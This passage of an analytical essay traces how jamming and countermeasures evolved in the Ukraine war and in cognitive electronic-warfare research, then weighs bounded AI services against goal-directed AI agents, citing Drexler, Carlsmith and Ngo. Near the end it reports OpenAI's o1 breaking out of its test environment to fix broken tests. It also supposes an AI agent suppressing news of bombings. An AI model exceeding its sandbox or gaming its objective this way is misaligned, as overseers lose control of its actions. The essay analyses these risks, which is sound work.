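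Ukraine has kept using satellite-guided bombs. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) describes Ukrainian aircraft routinely dropping GBU-39s, JDAMs with glide kits and French guided bombs in summer 2026. According to the commentary, slow decisions about targets, rather than jamming, limit the bombs' effect on targets that soon move away. Their routine use is evidence that they are still worth dropping, but the commentary gives no hit rates to show whether they are as accurate as before.

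### The control links of small drones

In 2023 FPV drones mainly used two radio bands, so jammer makers knew which frequencies to cover. Molloy describes how pilots spread across a much wider range of frequencies over the next two years. Defenders then needed many more jammers to protect the same stretch of front, and their coverage still has gaps.

Pilots also began to replace analogue video with digital. Anyone with a portable receiver could tune in to an analogue picture and see where the drone was heading. Digital links can jump between frequencies in a pattern that outsiders don't know, which makes them harder to watch and to jam. Some drones now carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, and jamming those networks would also cut off nearby phones.

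A bigger change came in 2024 with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio link to jam. As with the heat triggers in Iraq, no new setting could make the existing jammers work against them.

The Russians used these drones effectively in spring 2025, when they counterattacked Ukrainian troops who had occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* credits an elite drone unit called Rubicon with damaging or destroying hundreds of vehicles within weeks, which left the Ukrainians short of supplies until they retreated. The drones were part of a larger Russian attack, so they do not fully explain the retreat. According to an analyst who writes as Tatarigami, cited in the same article, fibre-optic models later made up 60 percent of Russian FPVs in certain key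 sectors.

Other drones can cut a fibre-optic drone's cable by flying across it, so by August 2025 most fibre-optic systems had a backup radio link, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). Defenders use shotguns, barriers, radar and acoustic sensors against fibre-optic drones. The Atlantic Council describes some of these defences as improvised and others as advanced systems that take longer to develop.

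Jamming went from being the main defence against small drones to being one of several. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) go too far when they write in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, that fibre-optic drones made the jamming race obsolete. Even in the sectors Tatarigami had in mind, four Russian FPVs in ten did not use fibre, and a participant in Molloy's study said that radio-controlled drones were still relevant. Jammers also still force the enemy to fly drones with a cable that can snag or break.

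Ukrainian drones that fly further than a cable can reach often depend on Starlink, the American satellite internet service. *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (Euromaidan Press, July 2026) cites a Reuters report that Russia had deployed ten large jammers against these links. Ukrainian forces had already destroyed two of them. Ten jammers can protect only a small part of a front about 1,200 kilometres long, and each is a valuable target.

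Ukrainian drones cause about 80 percent of Russian battlefield casualties despite the jamming, according to an estimate Molloy cites. Russian jammers may still be working, because Ukraine's monthly use of drones rose about twentyfold between 2024 and 2025. In a hypothetical case where jamming cut the hit rate from 40 percent to 10 percent while monthly drone use rose from 10,000 to 200,000, monthly hits would still rise from 4,000 to 20,000. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could likewise make up for better defences by planting more bombs.

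### Long-range drones and the defence of Kyiv

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Gerans, its own version of the Iranian Shahed drone, and with cheaper Gerbera drones that often serve as decoys. RUSI estimates that Russia makes more than 6,000 one-way drones a month. Most rely on satellite navigation for at least part of the flight.

Russia fits many of these drones with a jam-resistant antenna called Kometa, which has several receiving elements. Satellite signals arrive from above, while jamming usually comes from the ground. The electronics compare what each element receives and can cancel signals from the jammer's direction while keeping the rest. The number of elements limits how many directions the antenna can cancel, so defenders can defeat it by jamming from enough places at once.

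Ukraine's General Staff once said that it could already counter Russia's Kometa antenna, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine already able to counter Russia's Kometa EW system*. If that was true, Russia then improved the antenna. Kostiuk and colleagues report that better Russian antennas pushed the Ukrainians from plain noise jamming towards spoofing. In May 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense official explains how Russia upgraded its Gerbera drones* reported that better antennas had appeared even on Gerberas, which suggested that Russia could now make these antennas in large numbers.

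The pace picked up that autumn. On 12 September Channel 24's *Россия модернизирует "Шахеды" и ракеты для обхода РЭБ* (2026) reported that Gerans had better inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements, and that larger antennas were on the way. On 9 October UNN's *рф оснастила "Шахеды", которыми атакует Киев, новыми 32-элементными антеннами* (2026) reported that Ukrainians had found 32-element antennas on drones attacking Kyiv. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that by early November officials and experts were saying Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers for each upgraded drone.

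The Ukrainians had four weeks' warning, more than the RAF had of the German SN-2 radar, but they could do little with it. Although they knew roughly what was coming and how to beat it, they still had to build and place the extra jammers, and the Russians could respond by adding even more elements.

Russia has also responded to jamming with drones that navigate without satellites. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Gerans that, much like Storm Shadow, compare the ground below with stored pictures, a process that jamming does not affect.

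Russian operators can also steer some Gerans by radio from inside Russia, through a network in which each modem can pass signals on to others. To block these signals, the Ukrainians built a "dome" of jammers over Kyiv, with antennas and other equipment at hundreds of sites. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reports that all the major Ukrainian makers of such equipment worked around the clock and finished the job in a few weeks. The dome forced the Russians to pause and upgrade their drones.

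The update took much longer if measured from when the weapon appeared. A photograph with Safronov's article shows a radio-controlled Geran from September 2025, and news of the dome came in November 2026. If the Ukrainians finished the dome shortly before then, troops and civilians in Kyiv had waited about a year for a counter that took weeks to install.

Many of these reports rely on one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who advises the Ukrainian government. He is well informed because he examines the drones and their signals, but he also has reasons to praise Ukrainian jamming and to stress new Russian threats that need money to counter. News articles that quote him are also not independent of one another.

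Besides jamming, Ukraine relies on mobile teams with guns, small missiles and interceptor drones, which according to RUSI now destroy most of the Gerans and Gerberas it shoots down. *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (Euromaidan Press, May 2026) quoted the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that interceptor drones had doubled their kills since the start of the year. He added that Ukraine had fielded more than twice as many interceptors, so the average interceptor was no more successful than before.

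Russia tried several ways to protect its drones from interceptors, including rear-view cameras and small jammers. It also built a faster jet-powered model, the Geran-4. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors on which Ukraine depends.

On 6 October, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* that nearly half of the jet-powered drones were getting through. Three weeks later, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that some units were stopping around 80 percent. The second figure probably reflects real progress, but it covers only selected units, while the first seems to cover the whole country. The Euronews article also says that recent restrictions on American satellite services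 had shown how much Ukraine's defence depended on them.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Engineers can make a drone less dependent on its link to the pilot instead of protecting that link. In the simplest version, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software tracks it with the camera and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. More advanced software can also find the target.

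In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues found that most front-line uses of AI were narrow tasks such as final guidance, route correction and tracking. People still made the decisions to kill, and problems with communication and reliability made small teams of humans and machines more practical than autonomous swarms. In June, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported that AI was already flying some drones at targets but that human pilots still flew most of them.

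The most favourable reports concern attacks on the roads behind the Russian front. Euromaidan Press (2026) described Ukrainian drone units hitting hundreds of Russian trucks a day in June and forcing supply convoys onto longer routes. Many of the drones had onboard targeting. One of these, the American-designed Hornet, can spot a target and home in on it. The Russians had sent more jammers, but jammers work only on drones that need a distant operator.

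Onboard targeting very likely helped, but RUSI's account of the same summer points to Ukraine's long-range attacks, which had drawn Russian air defences away from the front and so let more drones of all kinds through. A fair test would compare similar drones with and without the software on the same roads in the same weeks.

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov said that one set of jammers had blocked the drones' satellite navigation and the other had blocked radio control. The drones' onboard systems then selected targets, and the drones struck almost anywhere. They killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy.

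According to Beskrestnov, both countermeasures worked as intended. They may have protected power stations or military sites that the Russians wanted to hit, but they could not bring the drones down, and a drone that misses its target in a large city can still hit people. Bombers in Iraq similarly lost the ability to choose their victims when they switched from radio triggers to pressure plates. The random pattern suggests that Russian target recognition was still crude. It was good enough to hit a city, which is much easier than finding a moving truck.

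### How each side organises its updates

Ukraine depends heavily on small groups close to the fighting. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers who work alongside combat units and directly with private developers. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, test countermeasures themselves and tell other units what works. Kostiuk and colleagues found that such units often devised defences against drones faster than the official purchasing system could respond.

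This cuts out most of the messages and approvals in the American process for threat libraries, and the person who sees the problem may know the person who can fix it. But it also means a good fix can stay in one brigade and hundreds of makers produce parts that don't fit together. Molloy reports that Ukrainian industry has begun to standardise its designs to escape what people call a "zoo of drones".

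GIS Reports concludes from captured equipment and intercepted messages that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine, but then produces proven ideas in large numbers. The Kometa antenna is an example. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 of the navigation modules for drones and missiles. If Russia used 6,000 drones a month with one module each, 100,000 would last about 17 months. Such a large order makes the upgrade cheap and common, but it could also leave Russia with many identical antennas if the Ukrainians find a flaw in them.

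The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Russian forces made the first JDAMs less effective within weeks because they could use jammers they already had, and Rubicon used fibre-optic drones on a large scale before Ukraine had a good countermeasure. Ukraine built the dome over Kyiv as a national project involving the General Staff, two ministries and the president's office, because hundreds of sites across the capital were too many for any workshop to handle.

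Western manufacturers had the least direct contact with the front in 2023. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Post that many of them lacked the urgency of their Russian counterparts. They also had fewer ways to learn quickly, because the Ukrainians had to send reports through the Pentagon and hope they reached an engineer.

### How long a new method lasts

People who follow the war often say that a new method works for only weeks or months. Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", which is reasonable but leaves out how long the advantage lasts. The more specific estimates measure different things.

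| Method | Estimate | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First JDAM guidance | Weeks before the hit rate fell | The Washington Post, May 2024 | Ukrainian military assessment |
| Repaired JDAM guidance | About two months to the lowest hit rate | The same | The same |
| Excalibur shells | Several months | The same | Observed hits, few of them late in the period |
| HIMARS rockets | About a year at full accuracy | The same | Officials' recollections |
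| Guided weapons in general | Less than a year | The same | A forecast by Ukrainian officials |
| Drones and their counters | Innovation cycles of weeks | Molloy, 2026 | Interviews from 2024 to 2026 |
| Phases in the development of drones | About six months each | Kostiuk and colleagues, February 2026 | Eight phases in four years |
| Fibre-optic control | About two years or more against jammers | Kostiuk and colleagues; Molloy | In use since 2024, with no radio link to jam |

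Only the JDAM and Excalibur estimates rest on hit rates, and both describe 2023. Molloy's "weeks" summarises how fast people in the war innovate, not how long each innovation works. A workshop may release a new version every three weeks while the enemy still struggles with one from last year. The six-month figure is an average, and older kinds of drone stayed in use when a new phase began.

The officials' forecast of less than a year seems to have been too short for at least one weapon, the GBU-39. Ukrainian aircraft were still dropping it in summer 2026, more than two years after the forecast, although nobody has published a recent hit rate.

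The estimates are easier to reconcile if they refer to different sizes of change. A method worked for weeks or a few months when the enemy could answer it with more of the equipment it already had, as the Russians did by adding jammers against the JDAM. Changing radio bands probably belongs in this group too, though in Molloy's account the whole move across the spectrum took a year or two. Fibre-optic cable stayed effective much longer because no jammer could stop it, and the defenders had to develop and produce other ways to find and shoot down the drones.

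## Equipment that adapts during a mission

Ukrainian workshops can change a drone's radio within weeks, but some modern radars can change their signal with every pulse, which is too fast for any human team to respond. Since the early 2010s, engineers have been trying to build cognitive electronic warfare equipment, which uses machine learning to recognise and counter unfamiliar signals during a mission.

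Radars that generate their signals in software are the hardest to recognise. Vedula and colleagues explain that such a radar can even transmit random, noise-like pulses. These pulses have so few fixed patterns that a threat library can list almost nothing about them.

### Choosing a response or learning one

Adaptive equipment chooses among responses that engineers prepared in advance. Vedula and colleagues describe it as adding a decision tree to the threat library, which lets it recognise partial matches and allow for anticipated changes, such as damage to the enemy's antenna. Cognitive equipment also retrains itself during use, so it can develop responses that were not loaded beforehand.

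In the invented example, Radar K's operators raised its pulse rate from 2,000 to 3,100 pulses a second. An adaptive receiver might have a rule that treats any signal with Radar K's frequency and pulse length as a probable Radar K, whatever its pulse rate. That rule would have warned the first pilot, although it might also have caused false alarms about merchant ships. But if the enemy had also made Radar K resistant to every jamming technique in the aircraft's memory, the adaptive equipment would have had no effective technique to use. Cognitive equipment could vary its jamming, measure how the radar reacted and keep whatever worked.

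In the talk *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026), who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, describes a scale that runs from looking up answers to full learning, and advises engineers to move along it in small steps.

### The loop in flight

The equipment first measures each pulse and compares it with its library, as an ordinary warning receiver does. If nothing matches well enough, it tries to find other pulses from the same source. Older methods look for a regular rhythm, which a radar can avoid by varying the gaps between its pulses. A newer method trains a neural network to give similar codes to pulses from the same radar, then looks for clusters of similar codes. The clusters do not need to be labelled, so the equipment can follow a radar it has never detected before.

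Next it infers the radar's purpose from its behaviour. A radar that suddenly switches on, changes its signal and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft is probably a threat, even if its signal is new.

The equipment then has to choose a response. Haigh says a single radio unit has more than 1,000 adjustable settings, too many to try every combination, so a model uses the few results it has to estimate how well untried settings would work. After transmitting, the equipment compares the predicted effect with the observed one and revises its estimates.

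Suppose noise jamming has broken a radar's tracking in two of four attempts and false echoes have done so in three of four. The jammer should mostly use false echoes but sometimes try noise again, because four attempts are weak evidence and the radar may have changed. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) applied it to a jammer that chose its signal type, power and burst length. They proved that against an unchanging radio link, the jammer would settle on the best strategy, judged by the errors it caused and the energy it used.

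When an enemy changes its equipment, old results become misleading, and experimenting to get new ones takes time. If only one of a jammer's ten techniques works and each takes two seconds to test, the jammer will need 11 seconds on average to find the right one, which may be too long if a missile is already on its way.

### Why the loop is hard to build

An ordinary classifier trained on 100 radars will assign a new one to one of those 100 categories, so the equipment needs a way to detect when none of them fits. Even sorting the pulses is difficult when nobody knows how many radars are transmitting. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) tested the clustering method on simulated signals from up to 110 transmitters, about nine of which were active in each short sample. It used the F1 score, which is 1 if the program groups all of each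 radar's pulses together and includes no others. In one set of tests, giving the network the pulses' actual arrival times instead of just their order raised the score from 0.37 to 0.87. On the full test set, however, the best version scored only 0.58. Grouping mistakes affect every later step, because if the program puts pulses from two radars in one group, the equipment will try to work out the purpose of a radar that does not exist.

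Agnihotri and Kaur used simulated data because governments keep real recordings secret. *BladeSEI* (2026) provides a public set of radar pulses recorded over the air. It is meant for methods that identify a transmitter by small quirks in its hardware, which may persist when software changes the signal.

It is also hard to tell whether jamming has worked, because the enemy can hide the effect. Suppose technique A blinds a radar on six passes out of ten and technique B on three. To mislead the jammer, the radar's crew keeps transmitting normally when blinded and switches off for a few seconds when it can see. A jammer that counts each shutdown as a success will score A at four out of ten and B at seven, and will learn to use the worse technique. North Vietnamese crews switched their radars on and off for other reasons, but this would also have made such a jammer's counts unreliable.

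The equipment may also have very few examples to learn from. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may kill somebody before anyone has observed it several times. One remedy is to train a large neural network before the mission, freeze most of it, and retrain only its last layer in flight, which requires far less data and computing power. Engineers can also build in what they know about physics, so that the equipment does not have to learn it. The large network still needs realistic training data, and in 2021 Vedula and colleagues thought the shortage of such data was perhaps the biggest obstacle to the whole idea. Most recordings of enemy signals were poor, old or unlabelled.

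Testing is difficult because the equipment changes after the testers have approved it. Every aircraft of a type can carry the same tested threat library, but if two aircraft learn from different signals, one could come to classify a radar as a threat while the other does not. Haigh therefore wants testers to assess the learning process instead of the finished model, including how much data the equipment needs, how fast it learns and how accurate its confidence estimates are. For example, testers could present 100 radars that were absent from the training data, count the encounters needed to counter each one, and check that the equipment still recognises familiar radars afterwards. They would have to choose their transmitters carefully because, as Vedula and colleagues point out, the equipment might learn to recognise quirks of the test range's transmitters rather than those of enemy radars.

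### From DARPA's programmes to flight tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two related programmes. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures aimed to let aircraft automatically generate countermeasures to unknown radars in real time. The other, described in DARPA's *BLADE*, dealt with enemy radio communications. It aimed to detect new radio threats, create countermeasures in the field and judge their effect from changes a receiver could pick up.

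The radar programme moved through three phases. BAE Systems' *Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats* (2013) announced the company's first contract, for algorithms that could work with existing equipment. BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) promised a prototype. In the third phase, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract*, the company was to complete the algorithms and prepare to move them to aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters, which include the F-35.

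Paul Tilghman, who managed such programmes at DARPA, told AFCEA that cognitive equipment would characterise an enemy system and devise a countermeasure in real time. Vedula and colleagues quote him as saying that some initial studies had used simpler problems, such as training a neural network to tell whether a signal used AM or FM. In March 2021, the Air Force was still asking companies for F-15 technology that was at least mature enough to work in a laboratory.

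Koslov, still in command of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, similarly said in June 2024 that cognitive electronic warfare was real, but that boxes able to make and carry out decisions at the front were "still a few years away", Breaking Defense reported. Retraining the best algorithms required racks of servers, and a single jamming pod might not pick up an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it. Koslov preferred to send recordings to Eglin, where specialists could combine data from sensors around the world. The Air Force was already paying for learning software to help them. Its 2024 budget request included a cognitive system for the wing that would improve reprogramming for the "next sortie" rather than the current one, according to Defense Daily.

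In December 2024, Raytheon tested a warning receiver with machine-learning software on an Air National Guard F-16, according to a company announcement reported in Shephard Media's *Raytheon completes flight test on AI-powered radar system for fourth-generation aircraft* (February 2025). The software helps to process signals and rank threats. According to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Tests World's 1st AI-Powered Radiation Warning Receiver*, actively countering enemy radars was a goal for later versions, so the receiver covers the first half of the loop. The reports do not show that it retrains itself in flight. Defense and Munitions reported that Raytheon expected purchases for several types of aircraft to begin in early 2025.

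L3Harris (2026) described a flight test in which drones sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the data. Software on one drone then sent the following drones along a safe route without human input. The system responded to the threats on its own, but only by avoiding them. Avoiding a radar is much easier than learning to jam it, because the drone does not have to judge whether it has fooled the enemy's receiver.

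These were flight tests, and both companies had an interest in describing them as successes. The tests do not show how well the equipment would cope with an enemy trying to mislead it. Combat would be a better test, but an air force whose jammer learned a new technique in battle would have good reason to keep it secret. Drones in Ukraine already use machine learning to recognise targets in combat, but recognising a truck in an image is a different task from learning a new jamming technique.

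### Two experiments from 2026

Two recent papers give much more detail about what learning systems can do in a laboratory. In *Evaluation of a Hybrid Neural–Polynomial Deep Q-Network for Switching-Aware Spectrum Selection*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to keep a transmitter away from interference. At each step the network chose one of eight channels in a Wi-Fi band, and it lost a tenth of a point whenever it switched. The researchers trained ten copies by trial and error and tested each copy on 20 runs of 100 steps per setting. They compared the network with simple rules and with a more conventional network of about the same size.

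In three tests, the interference swept across the channels in a fixed order. A rule given the starting point and direction scored 98.6, the highest possible score, in all three. It avoided all interference and switched channels in 14 percent of steps. The network averaged between 95.1 and 96.7 and switched channels in 30 to 38 percent of steps. In three other tests, the interference moved at random, and the network did not reliably beat a rule that stayed on a channel until its quality fell below a set level. The network did not reliably beat the conventional network in any of the six tests.

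Pan and colleagues say the sweeping tests were not an equal contest between rules and learning, because the rule had information that the network lacked. The tests do show why good intelligence remains valuable. If analysts know how a jammer behaves, programmers can build that knowledge into the equipment instead of making the equipment discover it. The experiment was also far from field conditions. It replayed measurements from wireless cards 20 or 40 centimetres from a small jammer, used no radar and had no opponent that reacted.

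Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) did include a reacting opponent in *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation*. They trained a radar and a jammer against each other, using a method based on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The radar could transmit a pulse that swept across frequencies, or a decoy pulse followed by the real one. The jammer could transmit noise or send back delayed copies of the radar's pulse. Before each decision, the software simulated 100 possible continuations of the contest. The researchers trained one side until it won more than 55 percent of 100 rounds, saved that version, and then trained the other side against it. They repeated this until they had seven versions of each.

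The radar's average probability of detecting its target was about 0.86 against the weakest jammer and 0.56 against the strongest, which is below the 0.6 that the researchers required for a win. It did better than three other learning methods at all four jammer levels tested, but the researchers did not compare it with rules written by an expert.

The researchers then ran the trained software on laboratory hardware that produced and received real signals. The radar's detection probability stayed above 0.63, but they had paired their best radar with a jammer two levels below the best. Each decision took 29 milliseconds, in which time a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would send 29. That is fast enough to adjust between groups of pulses but not to respond to each pulse.

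The training does not transfer easily to a real mission. The radar trained on tens of thousands of practice episodes, far more than any aircraft could get in flight. Xie and colleagues also calculated the jammer's reward from the radar's own detection probability, which a real jammer has no access to. In the hardware test, both sides used policies they had already learned. The experiment shows that a machine can learn good tactics in simulation and apply them quickly to real signals, but not that it can learn a new countermeasure from a few encounters with an enemy.

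### Kaliningrad and the Arctic

Vedula and colleagues used two scenarios to compare the existing update process, rapid data updates and equipment that learns. Both scenarios are invented, so the results are judgements rather than measurements from trials.

In the first scenario, NATO has to disable the air defences of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Its first strikes may reveal radar behaviour that nobody has recorded. Even if new data were ready, loading it through the existing process could take days, so commanders would probably fly with the old data and send more surveillance aircraft. With rapid updates, a fighter would record the new behaviour, computers near the front would write the data under human supervision, and aircraft might receive it during the mission. Equipment that learns would revise its response on board the aircraft.

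In the second scenario, cargo ships refuse to pay Russia for using the sea route along its Arctic coast, and heavy interference leaves them stranded. Western forces pick up signals that may come from missile radars or decoys. Delivering data faster would not help much, because programmers would not know which signals were real and the region has few bases to support rapid updates.

| Scenario and measure | Existing process | Rapid data updates | Learning equipment |
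|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliningrad, best speed | Days | Minutes | Seconds |
| Kaliningrad, accuracy | Low, because updates do not arrive in time | Limited to small changes in the threat | Improves continuously |
| Arctic, best speed | No useful update | Not available | Seconds |
| Arctic, accuracy | No better than the software at the start | Not available | Improves continuously |

The last column applies only if learning equipment works as its designers hope. The Arctic scenario is a particularly hard test because Russia is deliberately sending false signals and the equipment would have few reliable examples of real ones. Vedula and colleagues suggest that the equipment could tell real threats from false ones by how each responded to attempted countermeasures. But that would mean transmitting against Russian equipment during a peacetime crisis, and they warn elsewhere that answering the interference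 in kind could lead to escalation. They also note that an enemy could build systems to fool the AI.

A test in April 2022 provides some evidence that updates can be rapid. An E-3G, a large radar surveillance aircraft, sent recordings by satellite from Texas to specialists at Eglin. *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* (Henley, 2022) reports that the specialists corrected faults in the data and sent back a new file within an hour, and that the crew could load it during the mission. The test did not include jamming of the satellite link, which would be likely in a war over Kaliningrad.

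Vedula and colleagues do not expect learning equipment to replace the reprogramming centres. It would still need libraries of known signals for training, and would work far better with good intelligence about the area. They expect demands on analysts to grow. They recommend testing learning software first on stored recordings and surveillance aircraft, where a mistake is less likely to kill a pilot than it would be in a fighter.

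### What a learning jammer cannot change

A learning jammer may revise its estimate of what a signal means, its ranking of techniques, and settings such as frequency, power and timing. People decide most other things before take-off.

Designers set the objective, which has to be something the equipment can measure. Since radar shutdowns protected aircraft over North Vietnam, a designer might reward a jammer for every shutdown. The jammer could then settle on a technique that makes radar crews switch off while the bombers are far away but not when the bombers come within range. It would score well while the air force lost aircraft. Somebody would have to compare the scores with the losses to find the fault, and then change the objective.

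The sensors also stay the same, so a jammer with only radio receivers cannot learn to notice a heat-seeking missile.

Designers also limit what adaptive equipment can do. Xie and colleagues' radar was limited to two kinds of pulse, though it could adjust them in many ways. A military jammer has more options, but its transmitter and operational flight program still limit them. Vedula and colleagues warn that engineers who add adaptive applications on top of an old flight program will have to update those applications whenever the program changes. The slow code releases that delay the F-35 could therefore delay its learning software too.

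Finally, commanders set the rules of use. They may forbid jamming near a civilian airport, on frequencies that friendly troops need, or before the enemy has fired. A forbidden frequency might work best, so engineers have to put that limit in a part of the system that learning cannot alter. If a ceasefire begins during the mission, somebody still has to send every aircraft the new rules.

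## What the military record implies for AI defences

A learning jammer adapts only within limits that people set before take-off. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a similar arrangement for advanced AI as a whole.

Drexler argued that developers could get the abilities of a general agent from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that progress would lead to such an agent, a single system that pursues wide-ranging goals of its own and improves itself. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but its only purpose would be translation. When people wanted something new, a separate development process would build, test and later upgrade a service for it. AI would gradually take over much of this development work.

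Drexler's argument starts from the fact that no single service needs every skill. Meeting new demands requires developing new skills, but that ability can belong to the development process instead of the product. The product then stays the same between updates, so testers can examine the version that people will use. Drexler concludes that general agents would offer no compelling practical value, but concedes that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents and that people could use services to build such agents.

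Self-driving cars show how the updates could work. The cars send their driving data to a central team, which trains better software and sends it back to the whole fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, a fault that appears once in a million miles will turn up about three times on the first day, while a single car would take about 90 years to encounter it. Drexler calculates that if developers fix each new fault promptly, a given car in a fleet of N has at most a 1-in-N chance of encountering it.

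The US Air Force already does something similar when it uses one aircraft's recordings to update many others. But an enemy, unlike a road hazard, can react to a fix and seek out the machines that don't have it yet. An attacker that finds a fault shared by 100,000 machines may be able to hit most of them before the update arrives.

Drexler relies mainly on preparation to defend against deliberate attackers. AI services would invent attacks and defences in design contests that favoured the attackers, and people would deploy the best defences in advance, with ample resources. Israel's navy did this on a small scale before 1973, but for a missile it had already seen in action.

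### The case for a system that plans

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that we should expect people to build AI agents anyway, meaning systems that use a model of the world to choose actions that promote their objectives. Carlsmith considers this a powerful and general way to get results, especially in a complex, novel environment with few chances for trial and error, and gives military goals as one example. An enemy that keeps changing its methods creates this sort of environment, though Carlsmith's argument is not about jammers or threat libraries. A defence that could plan might work out what the enemy was doing and respond to a method nobody had seen before, whereas a fixed tool has to wait for its developers to update it.

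In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) adds that people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks and pick up new tasks quickly. An AI system that could do this would not need constant retraining, so it would be more efficient than a set of separate services. Ngo sees a dilemma for the services model, because powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

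*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective, so they may not get to choose whether it remains a tool. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still working on the task its testers had set, so this is weak evidence that it had goals of its own. But it does show that a model given a limited task may still go beyond the limits of its test environment to complete it.

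Carlsmith is more cautious, because people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need a particular ability just because humans use it for the same task. Narrow systems can also plan when combined. For example, one system could propose business plans, another could predict their effect on earnings, a third could predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four would be designed to maximise earnings, but together they would plan as an agent does. A defence built from services can therefore still involve planning, but people can more easily check the steps and do some of them themselves.

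### Speed without broader goals

The slow updates in the military record show that defences need to adapt quickly, but not that they need an agent with general goals. American programmers usually took six months to write new threat data, while some radars can change their signal with every pulse. A learning jammer can change its technique within seconds while its task stays the same.

Broader goals also would not have closed some of the worst gaps. When bombers in Iraq switched to heat triggers, even a jammer able to identify the problem could not have stopped them. Somebody had to design a decoy, pay for it, build thousands and ship them to Iraq. An AI agent could have done that only with authority over laboratories, budgets and factories, and it would then have been doing JIEDDO's job rather than the jammer's.

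The objection is stronger for defences that consist mostly of software. An agent protecting a computer network might write a new tool in minutes, without needing a factory. In Drexler's model, though, a development service could write the same tool just as quickly, and a separate service could test it before anyone relied on it. Testing would take some time, but it would catch some of the mistakes that an agent in a hurry would put straight into use.

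### Planning beyond the tool

The successes of human organisations are better evidence for broad planning than for faster updates to narrow tools, because those organisations did much more than update their tools. American planners changed the B-52s' route out of Hanoi, Ukrainian troops sent drones to destroy jammers before firing rockets, and JIEDDO helped troops find and arrest bomb makers. Raids, extra troops and the Sunni Awakening probably did more than any device to reduce attacks in Iraq in 2007.

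However, one system does not have to do all the planning. JIEDDO's work against bomb networks consisted largely of bounded tasks, such as searching databases, matching fingerprints and watching houses, and field commanders decided what to do with the results. AI services could do many of these tasks and leave the decisions to people.

How much time people have determines whether they can keep making those decisions. Drexler expects AI to control fast tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles, while people keep control of strategy. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options to people, and they can approve rapid responses in advance, as in American nuclear strategy.

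Most of the military record fits this division. Air Force planners took 29 days after the loss near Vinh to drop the B-52s' steep turn. A good adviser with no power to redirect the aircraft might have persuaded them to do so sooner. Most changes of strategy took days or months, so giving people a few hours to consider the options would have added little delay.

Every enemy in the military record planned at human speed. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once that person can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice. Carlsmith expects human involvement to slow work down more and more as AI gets faster. If attackers let AI do their planning, defenders might have minutes where the Air Force had weeks, and we cannot tell from past wars whether people could still make good choices in that time.

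JIEDDO's mission also shows why a broad goal could be dangerous in an AI agent. Its leaders wanted to stop bombs from swaying public opinion, and its staff did not need a rule against censoring the news. An AI agent with the same goal might find it easier to suppress reports of bombings than to prevent them, a kind of failure that is not possible for a jammer.

### Faster updates for a fixed tool

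AI could also help the people who update a fixed tool. RAND estimated that an average data update took more than seven months after someone recorded the signal. If AI cut the analysis and programming to a day, testing and loading would bring the total to about four days. The warning receiver's task and powers would stay the same.

Faster office work would not help anyone record the signal. The enemy can also use AI, and if both sides speed up equally, troops are no better protected. Testing could also become the bottleneck. If AI wrote 50 library entries a day and the laboratory could test only five, commanders would have to wait or accept untested data.

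### Filters against misuse

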